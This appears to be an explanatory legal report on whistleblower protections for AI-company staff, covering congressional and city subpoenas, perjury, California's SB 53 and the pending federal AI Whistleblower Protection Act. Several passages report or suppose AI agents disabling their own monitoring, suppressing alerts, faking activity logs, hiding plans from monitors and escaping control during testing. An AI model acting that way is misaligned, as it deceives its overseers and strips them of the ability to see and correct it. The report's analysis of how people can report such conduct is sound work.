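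In August, OpenAI had another chance to mention the access when it replied to House Democrats' questions about such incidents. If the people who wrote that reply already knew about Medicare, they knew of an affected government that OpenAI had not yet notified.

Kwon said OpenAI would notify affected organisations immediately, review its agents' tests back to November 2025, and support laws requiring companies to report breaches. Officials can check these commitments. His answers were more concrete than those in New York, partly because he is a senior executive and partly because Albanese had already made the breach public, which left little reason to deny it. Altman had declined to appear, and the Australian authorities could do little to force him because a parliament cannot readily enforce a summons against someone in another country.

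### What a subpoena overrides

A valid subpoena overrides a private confidentiality agreement. Many agreements include this exception and only require the employee to tell the company first, which gives it time to object. An objection is unlikely to stop a congressional committee. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects members of Congress and their staff from lawsuits to block a subpoena on a legitimate legislative subject.

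Suppose a Senate committee subpoenas a former tester who saw a model switch off its own monitoring program. She must say what the model did, even though she promised to keep test results secret. If the details include trade secrets, she can ask the committee to hear them in a closed session, but it may refuse. The company can still claim attorney-client privilege over any advice its lawyers gave her about the result.

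Congressional committees have long maintained that they can decide whether to accept a claim of attorney-client privilege. But in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Supreme Court wrote that recipients of congressional subpoenas have long been understood to keep that privilege. The remark was not necessary to the decision, so the point can still be disputed. New York law is clearer because a state statute applies the privilege to hearings held by local government bodies. At any of these hearings, the tester can also refuse to give answers that might incriminate her, though a company has no such right.

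Anyone who wilfully defies a congressional subpoena risks between one and twelve months in jail and a fine of up to $100,000. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, served four months in 2024 for refusing to cooperate with a House committee. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute such cases, and it rarely does.

A city council has much less power. Under New York's general rule for non-court subpoenas, the issuing body has to ask a judge to order compliance. The penalty for ignoring the subpoena itself is at most $50, plus any damages. Defying the judge's order would be contempt of court, which is far more serious. SpaceX, which is based in Texas, could also argue that the council cannot compel executives who live outside New York. The company therefore risked little in the short term by staying away, apart from bad publicity, while the companies that attended had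 to answer questions under oath.

### False answers and evasive ones

Lying to Congress under oath about something material is perjury, punishable by up to five years in prison. Lying to a committee without an oath can still break the federal false-statements law. Michael Cohen, Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty under that law in 2018 after lying in a written statement to two congressional committees. In New York, lying under oath to an official body such as the council about something material can bring up to seven years in prison.

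An evasive answer under oath is usually lawful if it is true. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer had asked a businessman whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered truthfully that his company had once had one, but did not mention that he had also had his own. The Supreme Court held that this was not perjury, because the questioner is responsible for noticing an evasive answer and asking again.

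The same would be true if a senator asked an executive whether anyone had warned him about monitoring, and he replied that his company took monitoring seriously. He would risk a perjury charge only if the senator pressed him and he falsely said no. "I don't know" can also be perjury, but a prosecutor would need to prove that he did know, for instance with an email he had answered. Emails like those OpenAI's employees sent to executives before the Hugging Face breach would make such a question risky to evade.

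A forecast is even harder to prosecute. Coxon told the council that he thought humanity would probably lose control of AI. He would have committed perjury only if he did not believe this, and his resignation suggests that he did.

### Interfering with a witness or punishing one

Under federal law, threatening a witness or corruptly persuading her to withhold testimony from Congress can lead to up to 20 years in prison, and corruptly obstructing a committee's inquiry can lead to up to five years. A company may tell an employee to get a lawyer or remind her of her confidentiality agreement, but it takes a serious risk if it threatens to cancel her shares unless she stays silent.

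A researcher has less legal protection once she has testified. One federal statute makes it a crime to harm someone's livelihood in retaliation for giving truthful information about a possible federal offence, but it only covers information given to law enforcement officers. Another covers retaliation against people who testify to Congress, but only when it involves violence, property damage, or threats of either. If a company dismissed a researcher the week after she testified to a Senate committee, prosecutors might have no obvious charge to bring. She would probably have to sue under a whistleblower statute that covered the subject of her testimony.

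Australia's Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 makes it an offence to penalise people, or take away a benefit from them, because they gave evidence to the federal Parliament or its committees, whatever the evidence was about.

New York comes closer to the Australian approach than Congress does. Its labour law protects current and former employees who testify at a public body's inquiry into something they reasonably believe was illegal or posed a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. An elected city council counts as a public body. The law would help someone who works in New York and describes a dangerous test result, even if the test broke no rule. It might not help an engineer in San Francisco, where several of the companies have their main offices. A general warning about extinction also might not be specific enough to qualify.

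Some of the bills the council discussed at the hearing would add to this. According to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*, one would extend the city's own whistleblower protections to employees and certain contractors who report AI-related conduct that threatens public health or safety. Its test, a "substantial and specific threat", is almost the same as state law's, so the bill would change less for people state law already protects. Another would pay people 25% of what the city recovered because of their complaint. Neither had become law at the time of the hearing.

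### Why volunteers have less protection

A former employee who testifies without a subpoena cannot say that the law forced her to speak. If she describes a confidential test result, her old employer can sue her for breach of contract. She could argue that public policy forbids courts from punishing truthful testimony about a danger, and she might well win, but she would have to pay a lawyer while the case went on. Meta's arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams shows how quickly a company can act on a contract, although it concerned her book rather than her testimony to the Senate.

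Committees sometimes send a "friendly" subpoena to a witness who is willing to testify but bound by a confidentiality agreement, so that she can show her former employer she had no choice. The subpoena protects only what she says in response to it. If she repeats the same information to a reporter, the agreement still applies.

Before the New York hearing, Menin invited current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially", as Chen reported. Coming forward confidentially has a legal advantage because the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from trade secret liability when they reveal a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That protection would not cover the same disclosure at a public hearing, or a confidential warning about a model that was dangerous but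 broke no law. A researcher with that kind of warning would be safer waiting for a subpoena.

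## California's protection for AI safety employees

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, can protect a safety employee who warns about a dangerous model even if her company has broken no law. The act also requires frontier developers to publish safety documents and to tell the state about serious incidents.

### Which employees the law covers

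SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company may not retaliate against a "covered employee". According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this means "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". For this purpose, there are four kinds of critical safety incident:

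- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and this leads to death, injury or property damage.
- A catastrophic risk, which the act limits to very large disasters, results in harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

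Someone who tests whether models can help build biological weapons, or who investigates escaped agents, almost certainly qualifies for protection. An engineer who trains models and happens to see an agent altering its logs probably does not, even if he has better evidence than anyone on the safety team. Ryan Beiermeister, the OpenAI executive who opposed "adult mode", would also have struggled to qualify, because sexual content is not the kind of danger the law covers.

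The definition excludes contractors unless a court decides they are legally employees, which happens fairly often under California's strict test. The act does not cover staff of outside evaluators. A former employee can sue over a warning she gave while employed, but the act does not clearly protect a warning she first gives after leaving.

Early drafts of the law also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late amendments that narrowed eligibility.

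### What an employee may report

A covered employee can report on either of two grounds. On the first, she needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. That is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of these things:

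- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage, and a model's output doesn't count if people could find much the same information elsewhere.

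Suppose a tester sees a model hide its plans from the program that monitors it. She has no lawbreaking to report under ordinary whistleblower law, but she may have a claim under SB 53 because evading control is on the act's list. She still has to connect what she saw to a disaster on the required scale, which is easier if the same model can break into hospital networks than if it can only cheat on programming tests. She can be wrong as long as her belief is reasonable. The act sets no probability at which a risk becomes "material", so a court would have to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough.

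The second ground is a breach of the act's transparency rules. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. An employee who reports that her team skipped a test the framework requires is therefore protected even if the model is harmless. But the company writes the framework, and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Staff have fewer breaches to report if the framework commits the company to less.

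Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This rule is not limited to statements to officials, so a misleading letter to individual members of Congress could break it, even though the federal law on false statements probably would not cover the letter.

### Recipients and the anonymous channel

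The act protects reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Employees may use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. A company may not use a contract or policy, including a confidentiality agreement, to block these reports.

Journalists, outside evaluators, city councils and state legislators are not on the list. Neither is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, even though it receives incident reports from companies and the public. A safety tester who sent her evidence there instead of to the attorney general might lose this protection. The act does not define "federal authority," which may or may not include a member of Congress.

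Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The employee only has to believe in good faith that there is a danger or a breach of the kind the act describes. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director the employee accuses.

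This is more than OpenAI promises in its published policy for AI safety concerns, which has no deadline for updates and sends only some cases to the board. OpenAI may do more in practice. The act does not require anyone to delay a release during an investigation, so a director who receives a quarterly summary may learn of a danger after the model is on sale.

### How a retaliation claim works

Imagine that a tester tells her director that the company skipped a required test. Eight weeks later, it dismisses her for using an unapproved messaging app. Her claim would proceed like this:

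1. She shows that she was a covered employee, that she told a permitted recipient, and that she had reasonable cause to believe the company had broken the transparency rules.

2. She shows that her report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The standard is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. The report does not have to be the only reason or the main one.

3. The burden then moves to the company. It must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her for legitimate, independent reasons even if she had said nothing. Records showing that it had dismissed other people for using the same app would help. A rule that everyone ignored would not.

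The California Supreme Court interpreted nearly identical wording in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) and held that an employee does not have to prove that the company's stated reason was a pretext. If the tester did use the app, she can admit it and still win, provided her report also contributed to the company's decision and the company cannot prove it would have made the same decision without the report.

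An employee can ask a court for a temporary order, such as one giving her job back, before it decides her case. She needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the judge must consider whether the dismissal would discourage her colleagues from using their rights. The order stays in force during an appeal, but it cannot stop the company from disciplining her for unrelated conduct.

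If an employee wins a retaliation suit, the court may order the company to pay her lawyers. The retaliation section does not list damages, but it leaves other legal remedies available, so she could probably recover lost pay. She would receive no share of any penalty, unlike someone who successfully reports a company to the SEC. The act's fines of up to $1 million per violation apply to breaches of the transparency rules, not to retaliation.

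### California's general whistleblower law

Labor Code section 1102.5 protects nearly all employees in California, including engineers with no safety duties. It covers reports to any government or law enforcement agency, to a superior, or to a colleague who can investigate, as well as testimony to a public body's inquiry. Employees are therefore protected when they go to the Office of Emergency Services or a legislative committee. The section also applies when an employer punishes an employee because the employer believes she may report in future. An employer that violates the section can owe the employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 in addition to damages.

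But the employee must reasonably believe that someone has broken a law or regulation. A warning about a dangerous but lawful model does not qualify. SB 53 narrows this gap for everyone by imposing new rules on companies, and it states that other employees may report violations of them under section 1102.5. The engineer who sees an agent altering its logs is protected if he reports that the company is ignoring its own framework, but probably not if he reports only that he fears the model is dangerous. A covered colleague with the same evidence might be protected even then.

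### The law and OpenAI's three dismissals

No court has applied these rules to Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around 1 October 2026. All three were probably covered employees, because their jobs were to assess whether models were safe. OpenAI could argue that research is different from responsibility for managing incidents, but that would be hard to maintain for Korbak and Balesni, whom it had also assigned to help investigate the Hugging Face breach.

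**Warnings to managers and executives.** The warnings went to permitted recipients, so the dispute would be about their content. Balesni proposed that AI companies avoid designs that make reasoning harder to read. A judge might consider this a recommendation for the industry rather than information about a specific danger at OpenAI. The researchers would have a better case if they had told managers that a particular model was already hard to monitor and capable of a catastrophic cyberattack, or that OpenAI was breaking its framework. It is unclear from their public statements whether they said either.

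**The conversation with a board member.** The law does not name directors among the recipients of protected disclosures. A director arguably has authority over every employee, but a single director usually cannot give staff orders. The question is harder at OpenAI because the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit Foundation, which is legally separate from the company that builds the models. Balesni has not publicly identified the board member. Whether a director qualifies would matter less if he gave the same information to the senior executive he says he also approached.

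SB 53 does not protect the talks with METR and Ryan Greenblatt, even where OpenAI had authorised them, because an evaluator is neither a government authority nor a colleague. Korbak and Balesni both say OpenAI dismissed them over their contact with outside safety organisations. If that was the whole reason, the dismissals may have been unfair, but they were probably not retaliation under this act. To show retaliation, the researchers would need evidence that their internal warnings also contributed.

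The letter of 8 October cannot have caused the dismissals, which had already happened. The researchers were no longer employees by then, and they also published the letter on X. It could still serve as evidence of what they had been worried about.

If the researchers proved that a protected warning contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to show a court what it had found to support its public claim of "a significant breach of trust". It would also have to persuade the court that it would have dismissed less outspoken employees for the same conduct. If Wang opened an email by accident, the company would have to explain why that justified dismissal. The disputed facts about authorisation and disappearing messages would matter most at this stage.

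Section 1102.5 would help the three researchers only if one of them had reported suspected lawbreaking internally or to the government. None is publicly known to have done so, and the petition Wang signed was not such a report. The researchers would normally have three years to sue under section 1102.5, so the absence of a lawsuit so far means little.

### When a company must report an incident

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Because the deadline depends on when the company discovers the incident, a company with poor monitoring can report later. For example, OpenAI's model reached Australian Medicare statistics in June 2026, but the company didn't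 find out until August. If the incident had qualified as critical, the 15 days would have started in August.

Large developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months.

The definition of a reportable incident is slightly narrower than the definition that determines which employees are covered. For instance, a theft of model weights is reportable only if it leads to death or injury, and property damage alone is not enough.

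The Hugging Face breach, which caused no deaths and far less than $1 billion in damage, was an early test of the reporting rule. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state Assembly hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the act was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

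The breach might still have qualified as deception by a model. METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, and OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills, not trying to provoke deception. It is harder to say whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. METR published its findings 16 days after Snow spoke, so he may have had less evidence than officials have now. The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's disclosure in October that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The public would not necessarily know if OpenAI had reported either episode to the state.

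California's law could have protected an employee who gave a warning before the breach, even if the breach was not reportable. The employee would have needed reasonable cause to fear a disaster, while most reporting categories require actual harm.

### Enforcement and official figures

No retaliation claim under SB 53 has become public, nor has any state fine against a developer. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing.

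Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 under California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. His office also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which would breach SB 53 too if those policies were part of the framework OpenAI must publish. The older laws may be easier to use because Bonta does not have to connect each misleading statement to a disaster on SB 53's scale.

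There are no official statistics yet. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish yearly anonymised totals of employee reports for the Legislature and governor, and the Office of Emergency Services must do the same for incidents. The reports themselves are exempt from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) noted that alleged trade secrets may be removed even from the copies sent to lawmakers. This secrecy protects employees who could be identified from the details of their reports, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether officials acted on them.

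### Criticism from both sides

Sayidali and colleagues object to the catastrophic threshold because federal government employees have long had protection for reporting a "substantial and specific" danger without having to show that it could kill dozens of people. The threshold is a serious weakness for an employee who foresees a smaller but still damaging cyberattack. But they describe the act as protecting safety reports only above the threshold, which overlooks its protection for reporting breaches of the transparency rules.

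Other critics were more positive. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticizes the law but welcomes its protected internal channel and its requirement to tell employees about their rights.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, regrets that Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required annual outside audits, and Wiener told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face breach. This is plausible but uncertain, because SB 1047 also would have required companies to report an incident only if it increased the risk of very serious harm.

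OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face breach. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. The proposals Engadget quotes would not widen protection for employees.

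In *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Scott Singer, Jon Bateman and colleagues argue that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A lower reporting threshold would bring in more reports, many of them trivial. OpenAI alone has acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A small office could not investigate all of those in depth, but a short notice of each would at least have given the state its own count.

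CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reported that business groups opposed SB 53. Some opponents of state AI laws want regulation but would prefer Congress to write it. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who opposed SB 1047, still takes that view. Anthropic also preferred a federal law but supported SB 53, arguing that AI would advance before there was "consensus in Washington". SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

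### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, does not appear to contain employee protections like California's, but New York's existing labour law already protects current and former employees, and many contractors, who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to require outside safety audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). It may or may not add protection for staff, but the state's general Whistleblower Act has covered reports of substantial and specific dangers since January 2025. An engineer in New York or Chicago who warns a government agency about a dangerous but lawful model may therefore be better protected than one in San Francisco, who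 would need to hold a safety job and fear a catastrophe.

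## United States federal law and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

State whistleblower laws help AI workers only in certain states. Federal law applies nationwide, but Congress has passed whistleblower statutes for one industry or one kind of wrongdoing at a time, and none yet for AI. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, pending in Congress since May 2025, would be the first such law.

### Existing federal statutes

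Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. The act protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud or breaches of SEC rules to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. Staff at Google and Meta already have this protection, and a stock listing by OpenAI or Anthropic would extend it to their employees. A listing would also give those employees more to report, because listed companies must describe their main risks to investors in regular filings, which employees can compare with what they see at work.

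The Dodd-Frank Act also covers private companies, because they can defraud investors. An employee whose company punishes her for reporting a securities violation to the SEC can sue in federal court and recover double her lost pay. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that this protection does not cover employees who have reported only inside the company.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity from lawsuits over trade secrets they reveal when confidentially reporting suspected lawbreaking to an official or a lawyer. This immunity does not stop an employer from dismissing them for the disclosure.

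| Law | A report it covers | A report it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | An engineer at a listed developer tells her manager that the company has assured shareholders a model passed a security test it failed. | She tells her manager that the model passed every test but has started hiding its plans. The company has not misled anyone. |
| Dodd-Frank | An employee of a private developer tells the SEC that the company raised money by describing safeguards that do not exist. | He sends the same evidence to a vice president, who dismisses him before he contacts the SEC. |
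| Trade secret immunity | A tester confidentially gives a state attorney general a secret design document that she believes is evidence of fraud. | She gives the document to an outside evaluator, or to an official because the design is dangerous but legal. |

Another statute comes closer to protecting warnings about danger, because it covers employees of federal contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", as well as lawbreaking and waste. A tester who reports a dangerous flaw in a model that her company supplies to a government department may therefore have a claim, but she probably doesn't if the model is experimental and has no connection to a federal contract.

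### What the bill covers

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The Institute for Law and AI wrote that the controversy over OpenAI's exit paperwork had helped convince lawmakers and others that a new law was needed.

The bill would protect "covered individuals", who are current or former employees or independent contractors. Unlike California's SB 53, it does not require them to have a safety job. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays a covered individual for work, so it would apply to a hospital or bank that uses AI as well as to AI developers.

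A report would have to concern one of two things:

- **An AI security vulnerability.** This is a failure or lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, for instance by theft.
- **An AI violation.** This is either a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

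William Saunders' claim that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen the company's best models fits the first category well. The Hugging Face breach does not fit it, because nobody acquired OpenAI's technology, so an employee who warned that agents might escape would have to rely on the second category.

The bill protects reports to these recipients:

- the US attorney general or the appropriate regulatory official;
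- a regulatory or law enforcement agency;
- any member or committee of Congress;
- a supervisor, or someone else working for the employer who the employee reasonably believes can investigate or correct the problem.

The bill does not specify whether a state agency counts as a "regulatory or law enforcement agency". *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, July 2026) recommends naming state regulators and attorneys general. It also notes that the bill covers violations of federal law but not state law. An employee who reported only that her company had broken California's SB 53 would not be reporting an "AI violation" under the bill.

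The bill would protect employees who report to individual members of Congress. This would have mattered in August 2026, when House Democrats asked OpenAI, in a letter that was not a committee request, whether anyone had warned it of an incident like the breach. Under the bill, an employee could have answered the question herself and been protected, provided the warning was about an AI violation. The bill also covers testimony in a congressional investigation, for which witnesses now have little protection against dismissal.

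### How a retaliation complaint would proceed

The bill borrows most of its procedure from a law that protects airline workers. A complaint would go through these steps:

1. The employee files a complaint with the Labor Department, whose workplace safety agency, OSHA, investigates claims of this kind.

2. She shows that her report contributed to the punishment. The employer then faces the same demanding burden of proof as under SB 53.

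3. If investigators find reasonable cause to believe her, the department can order the company to take her back while the case continues.

4. If the department has not made a final decision after 180 days, and she has not delayed the case in bad faith, she can move it to a federal court and ask for a jury.

5. If she wins, she gets her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The department or the court may add any other appropriate remedy.

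Gitau and colleagues read the bill as allowing an employee to sue within six years of the retaliation or three years of learning the key facts, whichever is later, up to a maximum of ten years. But she can only sue if she has first complained to the Labor Department. The airline law gives workers 90 days to do that, and the bill does not set a different deadline. An employee who believed she had six years could therefore lose her claim after 90 days. Congress could prevent this by writing a deadline for the first complaint into the bill.

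Employees could not sign away these rights, and a company could not force them into arbitration before they sought relief. The bill would not have stopped Meta's arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams over her memoir, because it does not protect books or interviews.

### Warnings about a danger that breaks no law

In the example from earlier sections, a tester discovers that a model hides its plans from the program monitoring it, but her company has broken no law. Unlike SB 53, the bill would not require her to connect what she saw to a catastrophe. She would have to reasonably believe that the danger was substantial and specific, and that the company had failed to respond to it appropriately.

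The second requirement, that the company failed to respond to the danger, is hard to meet when the company has only just learned of it. If a manager dismisses an employee the day she raises a danger, the company can argue that there was not yet a failure for her to report. If she waits a month to see what the company does, her legal position improves, but the model may already be on sale.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". They say it has no precedent in federal whistleblower law and could take years of court cases to define, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, "however cosmetic or insufficient". They slightly overstate the employee's burden when they say she would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, because the bill protects information about conduct she "reasonably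 believes" is a violation. But she would still need reasons for that belief, and the company will usually know more than she does about how it handled her warning.

Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring would have had a stronger case than most. The executives' reply, which put the release schedule first, would be good evidence that the company failed to respond to a danger. The employees would still have had to persuade a court that weak monitoring was a specific danger rather than a general weakness, and the bill would not have covered their conversations with The New York Times.

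As worded, the bill protects employees only if their belief is reasonable as well as sincere. Someone who sincerely but unreasonably thinks a chatbot is about to seize control of the power grid would not qualify. This is stricter than the standard Luskin describes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, which is that employees need only act in good faith.

### Reports to outside evaluators

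The bill does not protect a report to an organisation such as METR, which is neither a government agency nor part of Congress. An Anthropic employee could argue that the METR researchers in Anthropic's offices are people "working for the employer" who can investigate the problem. A court would probably reject this argument, because METR employs the researchers and publishes findings partly so that it can contradict Anthropic.

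Like SB 53, the federal bill would therefore not have protected the messages to METR sent by Tomek Korbak, the safety researcher who worked with METR on the breach investigation before OpenAI dismissed him. It might have protected any warnings he gave his managers about a danger to which OpenAI had failed to respond. An employee could seek protection by sending the same information to an evaluator and a member of Congress, but the company could still try to show that it had dismissed her solely for the message to the evaluator.

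The bill would also leave outside evaluators only partly protected. It would protect a METR researcher if METR, her employer, punished her, but not if OpenAI cut off her access. Gitau and colleagues propose extending coverage to anyone to whom an employer has given access to a non-public AI system or safety information under a written agreement. They compare this with the Supreme Court's decision in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), which extended Sarbanes-Oxley to employees of a public company's contractors.

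Under the extension, a judge might have to decide whether a developer withdrew access because of a critical finding or because the project had ended. Developers might respond by giving fewer outsiders access, unless their commitments or the law required them to provide it. Congress could reduce that risk by protecting evaluators from reprisals during an agreed period of access without giving them a right to renew it.

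### The bill's progress in Congress

The Senate referred the bill to its Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee on the day Grassley introduced it. The next month, 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has since become the seventh sponsor. But in May 2026, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 showed no action after the committee referral.

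In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote. However, a defence bill carries hundreds of unrelated amendments, and House and Senate negotiators drop many of them from the final text.

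Grassley then asked the Senate in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. The attempt failed. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending, but did not name an objector or give a reason. No public explanation from an objector has emerged.

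The failure is weak evidence of how much support the bill has. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reports that in the Senate's last week before the election campaign, members of both parties used objections to block a series of unrelated measures, including the Kids Online Safety Act. Senators also object for reasons unrelated to a bill's content, such as to insist on a committee hearing or to gain leverage over something else.

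Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent for his own bill requiring companies to have an AI "kill switch". But he told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections and probably also in the weeks after them. If Grassley's bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and a member will have to reintroduce it.

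### Pre-emption and the Great American AI Act

Congress can displace state law with federal law, which is called pre-emption. Grassley's bill contains no pre-emption clause, so an employee in California could use both the bill's protections and the state's.

The draft Great American AI Act is a much broader bipartisan bill. It has its own whistleblower protections, according to Sayidali and colleagues, who count the bill as progress only "to an extent". Its effect on state protections would depend on the wording of any pre-emption clause. A clause that barred states from regulating the development of AI models could remove SB 53's employee protections along with its transparency rules. General employment statutes, such as California's section 1102.5 and New York's labour law, would be more likely to survive.

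Section 1102.5 would be less useful even if federal law left it in place. If federal law displaced SB 53's duty to follow a published safety framework, an engineer whose company ignored its framework would have no violation to report. New York's law would be less affected because it also covers dangers that don't involve a violation of law.

In a December 2025 letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), whistleblower groups similarly argued that pre-emption would remove three protections for AI whistleblowers, including state safety standards. They cited the death of a teenager named Adam, saying that OpenAI's systems had reportedly detected warning signs but that no employee would have had legal protection to report such concerns outside the company. The groups probably overstate the gap, since section 1102.5 protects a California employee who tells a state agency that she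 reasonably believes a product breaks consumer law, though she would have to identify a law.

President Trump has also tried to restrict state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that told federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order also directed the Commerce Department to restrict some broadband funding for states that have such laws. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states". An order cannot repeal a state statute, but the government can ask a court to strike one down, and a state may weaken its own law to keep federal money.

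### How employees have fared at the Labor Department

How much the right to complain to the Labor Department helps employees depends on how the department handles complaints. Its record under comparable statutes has been discouraging for employees, although the most detailed studies are old.

- **Dismissals.** Gitau and colleagues cite a 2010 letter in which Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy complained that the department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases.
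- **Findings of merit.** Richard Moberly, a law professor, studied the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley cases in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007). Employees won 3.6% of cases at the investigation stage and 6.5% of appeals to the department's judges.
- **Settlements.** The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that about a fifth of the whistleblower complaints OSHA closed in 2007 ended in the employee's favour. Nearly all of those were settlements.
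- **Time.** The airline law gives investigators 60 days. The department's inspector general reported in 2020 that OSHA was taking about nine months on average to close a whistleblower investigation.

These figures do not show how an AI employee would fare now. Many early Sarbanes-Oxley complaints were dismissed because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a public company, and Congress extended the law to such subsidiaries in 2010. The GAO figure also covers many statutes, some with harder tests for employees. A low success rate can mean that investigators are too strict, that many complaints are weak, or that companies settle the strong ones early.

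The delays are stronger evidence about the bill because they affect good and bad claims alike. They make the right to go to court after 180 days the bill's most valuable procedural feature. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* defends the two-stage design because the department can resolve a case cheaply, and an employee who is tired of waiting can take it to a jury. If an ordinary investigation lasts nine months, almost anyone with a disputed case could go to court after six.

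Going to court costs more, though, and an AI company can afford to litigate for years. The employee recovers her legal costs only if she wins. OSHA would also need staff who could judge whether a model's behaviour amounted to a substantial and specific danger, and the bill provides no money to hire them.

### Proposals for wider coverage

Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but think its protection would come too late. The bill would make a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against an employee who has made a protected report, but it would not prohibit companies from asking for agreements that appear to ban such reports. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 GAO finding that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced. Gitau and colleagues have drafted a rule for AI modelled on SEC Rule 21F-17, which the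 complaint about OpenAI's agreements relied on.

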